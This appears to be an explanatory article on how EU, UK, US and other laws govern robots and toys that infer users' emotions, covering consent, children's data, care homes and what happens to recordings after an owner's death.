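After an older user dies, several parties could have a claim to the robot or its recordings. A son may want to hear his mother's voice again, the company may want her conversations for training, and a public agency that lent her the robot may want to pass it on to somebody else. The mother may have told the robot things because she thought her son would never hear them. If the software misread her, her son could also inherit a false record of sadness that she can no longer correct, and believe it.

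The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after they die. The regulation still protects living people whose words or faces are in the robot's records, such as visitors or a roommate. A sensible default would be for the company to delete the records a short time after the owner's death unless the owner had named someone to receive them. The robot could prompt the owner to choose during setup, and a carer could raise the subject again later.

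### Faces, voices and words under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from the body or behaviour, and include facial images and the sound of a voice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exclude software that infers emotion from written text from the definition, because the content of a sentence is not biometric data.

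Ryan's camera software would therefore fall within it, but its sentiment score for words, taken alone, should not. A toy like Gabbo that turns speech into text and answers "I'm sad" with sympathy also appears to fall outside it. Speech models that respond directly to a trembling voice are harder to classify. One with a setting for detecting emotion looks like an emotion recognition system. If a general model only sounds gentler when a user cries, its maker could argue that inferring emotion was never its purpose.

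EU guidelines also distinguish detecting a movement from inferring a feeling. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. Tega's engagement score measures how much a child's face moves, so a maker might present it as a count of movements, but it would be much harder to present the valence score that way. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft guidelines from 2026 class smartwatch software as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate.

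The law thus regulates reading emotions from faces and tone of voice more strictly than reading them from words. A widow's remark that she no longer wants to get up in the morning reveals far more than her facial expression does, but these rules don't cover a robot that analyses only the transcript. A maker could avoid them by removing the camera and ignoring tone of voice, and it might lose little by doing so because faces are such poor evidence of feelings.

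### Bans, duties and dates

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers. The law firm adds that the ban does not cover commercial uses outside work and education, such as a chatbot that detects customers' emotions from voice messages. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

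All other emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They will also need data that represent the people the system is for, so photographs of young adults would not be suitable for a robot sold to care homes. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but makers would have to state the measure behind a claim like UBTECH's 90%.

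These high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them with a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025, with fines from 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
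| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk rules for AI safety components in products such as toys | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay's effects can last longer than the table suggests. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market in December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private care home could buy a robot in November 2027 and use it for years without the maker ever having to meet those rules. Replacing the robot's language model might count as a significant change, which would give makers a reason not to improve old products.

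For now, the main protection outside work and education is the duty to inform. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The Commission's guidelines allow the notice to be written, spoken or shown as icons, depending on who is there and for how long. One example is a message before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

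The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the deployer does not have to explain why it is reading people's feelings. Article 50 does not require it to ask permission either. Because people must be told no later than their first exposure, a care home could argue that telling a resident with dementia once, on the day the robot arrives, is enough. The guidelines give some support for doing more, since they name older people, people with disabilities and continuous exposure as reasons to choose a different way of informing people. A small sign on the robot or a spoken reminder each morning would suit this resident better than a leaflet.

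Makers have a separate duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A three-year-old does not fit that description, and neither does a resident who seems to think the robot seal needs food. Under a recital to the Act, makers should take account of age and disability when a system is meant for people who are vulnerable for those reasons, so the maker of a dementia-care robot should not rely on what is obvious to an average adult.

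### Data-protection law

The GDPR covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. An organisation that collects personal data must normally tell people why it is collecting them, who will receive them, and how long it will keep them or how it will decide that. This applies to feelings inferred from words as well as from faces, so the GDPR still covers a toy that falls outside the AI Act's definition. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. For example, a daughter who agreed with one tap should not have to write to the company to withdraw her consent.

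Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A private care home might argue that it has a legitimate interest in noticing distress, provided that residents' rights do not outweigh that interest. A resident could object, but she would have to know and remember that she can.

Stricter rules apply to health data. A log that suggests depression reveals something about a person's health, though a smile that the robot detects but does not store probably doesn't. To keep such a log, the home would need explicit consent or another specific justification, such as providing health or social care. Biometric data get the same extra protection only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. Under that test, the voice template that lets a robot recognise and ignore the roommate has more legal protection than a score indicating that she looks miserable.

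Under the GDPR, if an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child is 16. Member states can lower this age to as young as 13. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and also has a code on children's data that includes a standard for connected toys.

### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for adults, but the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13. Companies that run online services for them, including connected toys, need verifiable consent from a parent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission updated the rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Parents can now consent to a service without letting the company disclose their child's data to others,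 unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Companies must also have a written data retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

The updated rules add voiceprints and facial templates to the list of personal information, because these can identify a child. The Commission had also proposed listing data derived from a child's voice or face, but dropped that phrase. The rules do not mention feelings, but an estimate of sadness may still be personal information when a company links it to a child's account. A company can collect a voice recording without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, does not disclose it and deletes it immediately. Under this exception, a toy could record "I'm sad", reply and delete the audio, but the company could not keep the recording to train speech recognition.

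Adults depend mostly on state law and company promises for protection. Illinois requires written permission before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Federal medical privacy rules bind doctors, insurers and firms working for them, so the data ElliQ collects may have more protection when Medicaid pays for the robot than when the user buys it.

New York and California have laws on AI companions that could cover robots as well as apps. New York's, in force since November 2025, describes systems that use AI or "emotional recognition algorithms" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in long conversations. California's, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders to take a break.

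Neither law requires operators to ask before estimating a user's feelings. New York's even encourages such estimates, since it requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. That is a defensible exception to privacy, and most people would probably want it. But it also gives companies a ready reason to analyse everything else the user says.

In 2017 Germany's telecoms regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, as a concealed listening device. The EU has since adopted a toy safety regulation that will require makers of connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health from August 2030. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before minors use AI for emotional companionship.

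### A nursery, a care home and a playroom

An EU nursery might want a robot like Tega that estimates from children's faces whether they are happy. If the nursery counts as an educational institution, the ban applies even if every parent consents. A nursery that provides only childcare might argue that it does not count. The medical exception could cover a robot used in an autistic child's therapy, but is unlikely to cover one that cheers up the whole class. The nursery could still use a toy that responds to what children say, because words are not biometric data. Such a toy could also misread a child's feelings, for example by mishearing "I'm sad". An American nursery would face no federal ban on either the robot or the toy.

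Under the AI Act, a care home may use a robot to read its residents' feelings but not its carers', because the home is the carers' workplace. The maker would have to design the robot not to estimate a nurse's mood, since a camera that follows the nearest face will often find hers. The home must tell residents and visitors that the robot reads feelings, and a clear notice at the door would probably be enough for visitors. The Act entitles a user's roommate only to this information, so if she wants the robot out of her room, she has to object under the GDPR or rely on the manager's good sense.

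The largest gap is in the rules for toys used at home. The AI Act does not treat people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a father who switches on a face-reading toy has no duty to tell the children who come to play. The company may count as a deployer if it runs the recognition on its own servers, but the Commission's published answers do not settle this. Many toys will also fall outside the product-safety rules due in 2028, which cover AI that serves a safety function. datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a music recommender in a connected toy does not serve such a function. A toy that reads faces will still be high-risk from December 2027, but one that relies on words will not be high-risk on that ground.

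Data-protection law applies to the toy's maker but exempts the father's purely household use. In practice, the company knows only about the child whose parent opened the account. In the United States, it needs parental consent to knowingly collect any child's information, but the toy may not be able to distinguish a visiting five-year-old from its owner, just as Gabbo mistook parents' voices for their children's. The visitor's parents will learn about the toy if the father mentions it when she arrives. He could also switch it off and put it away until she goes home.
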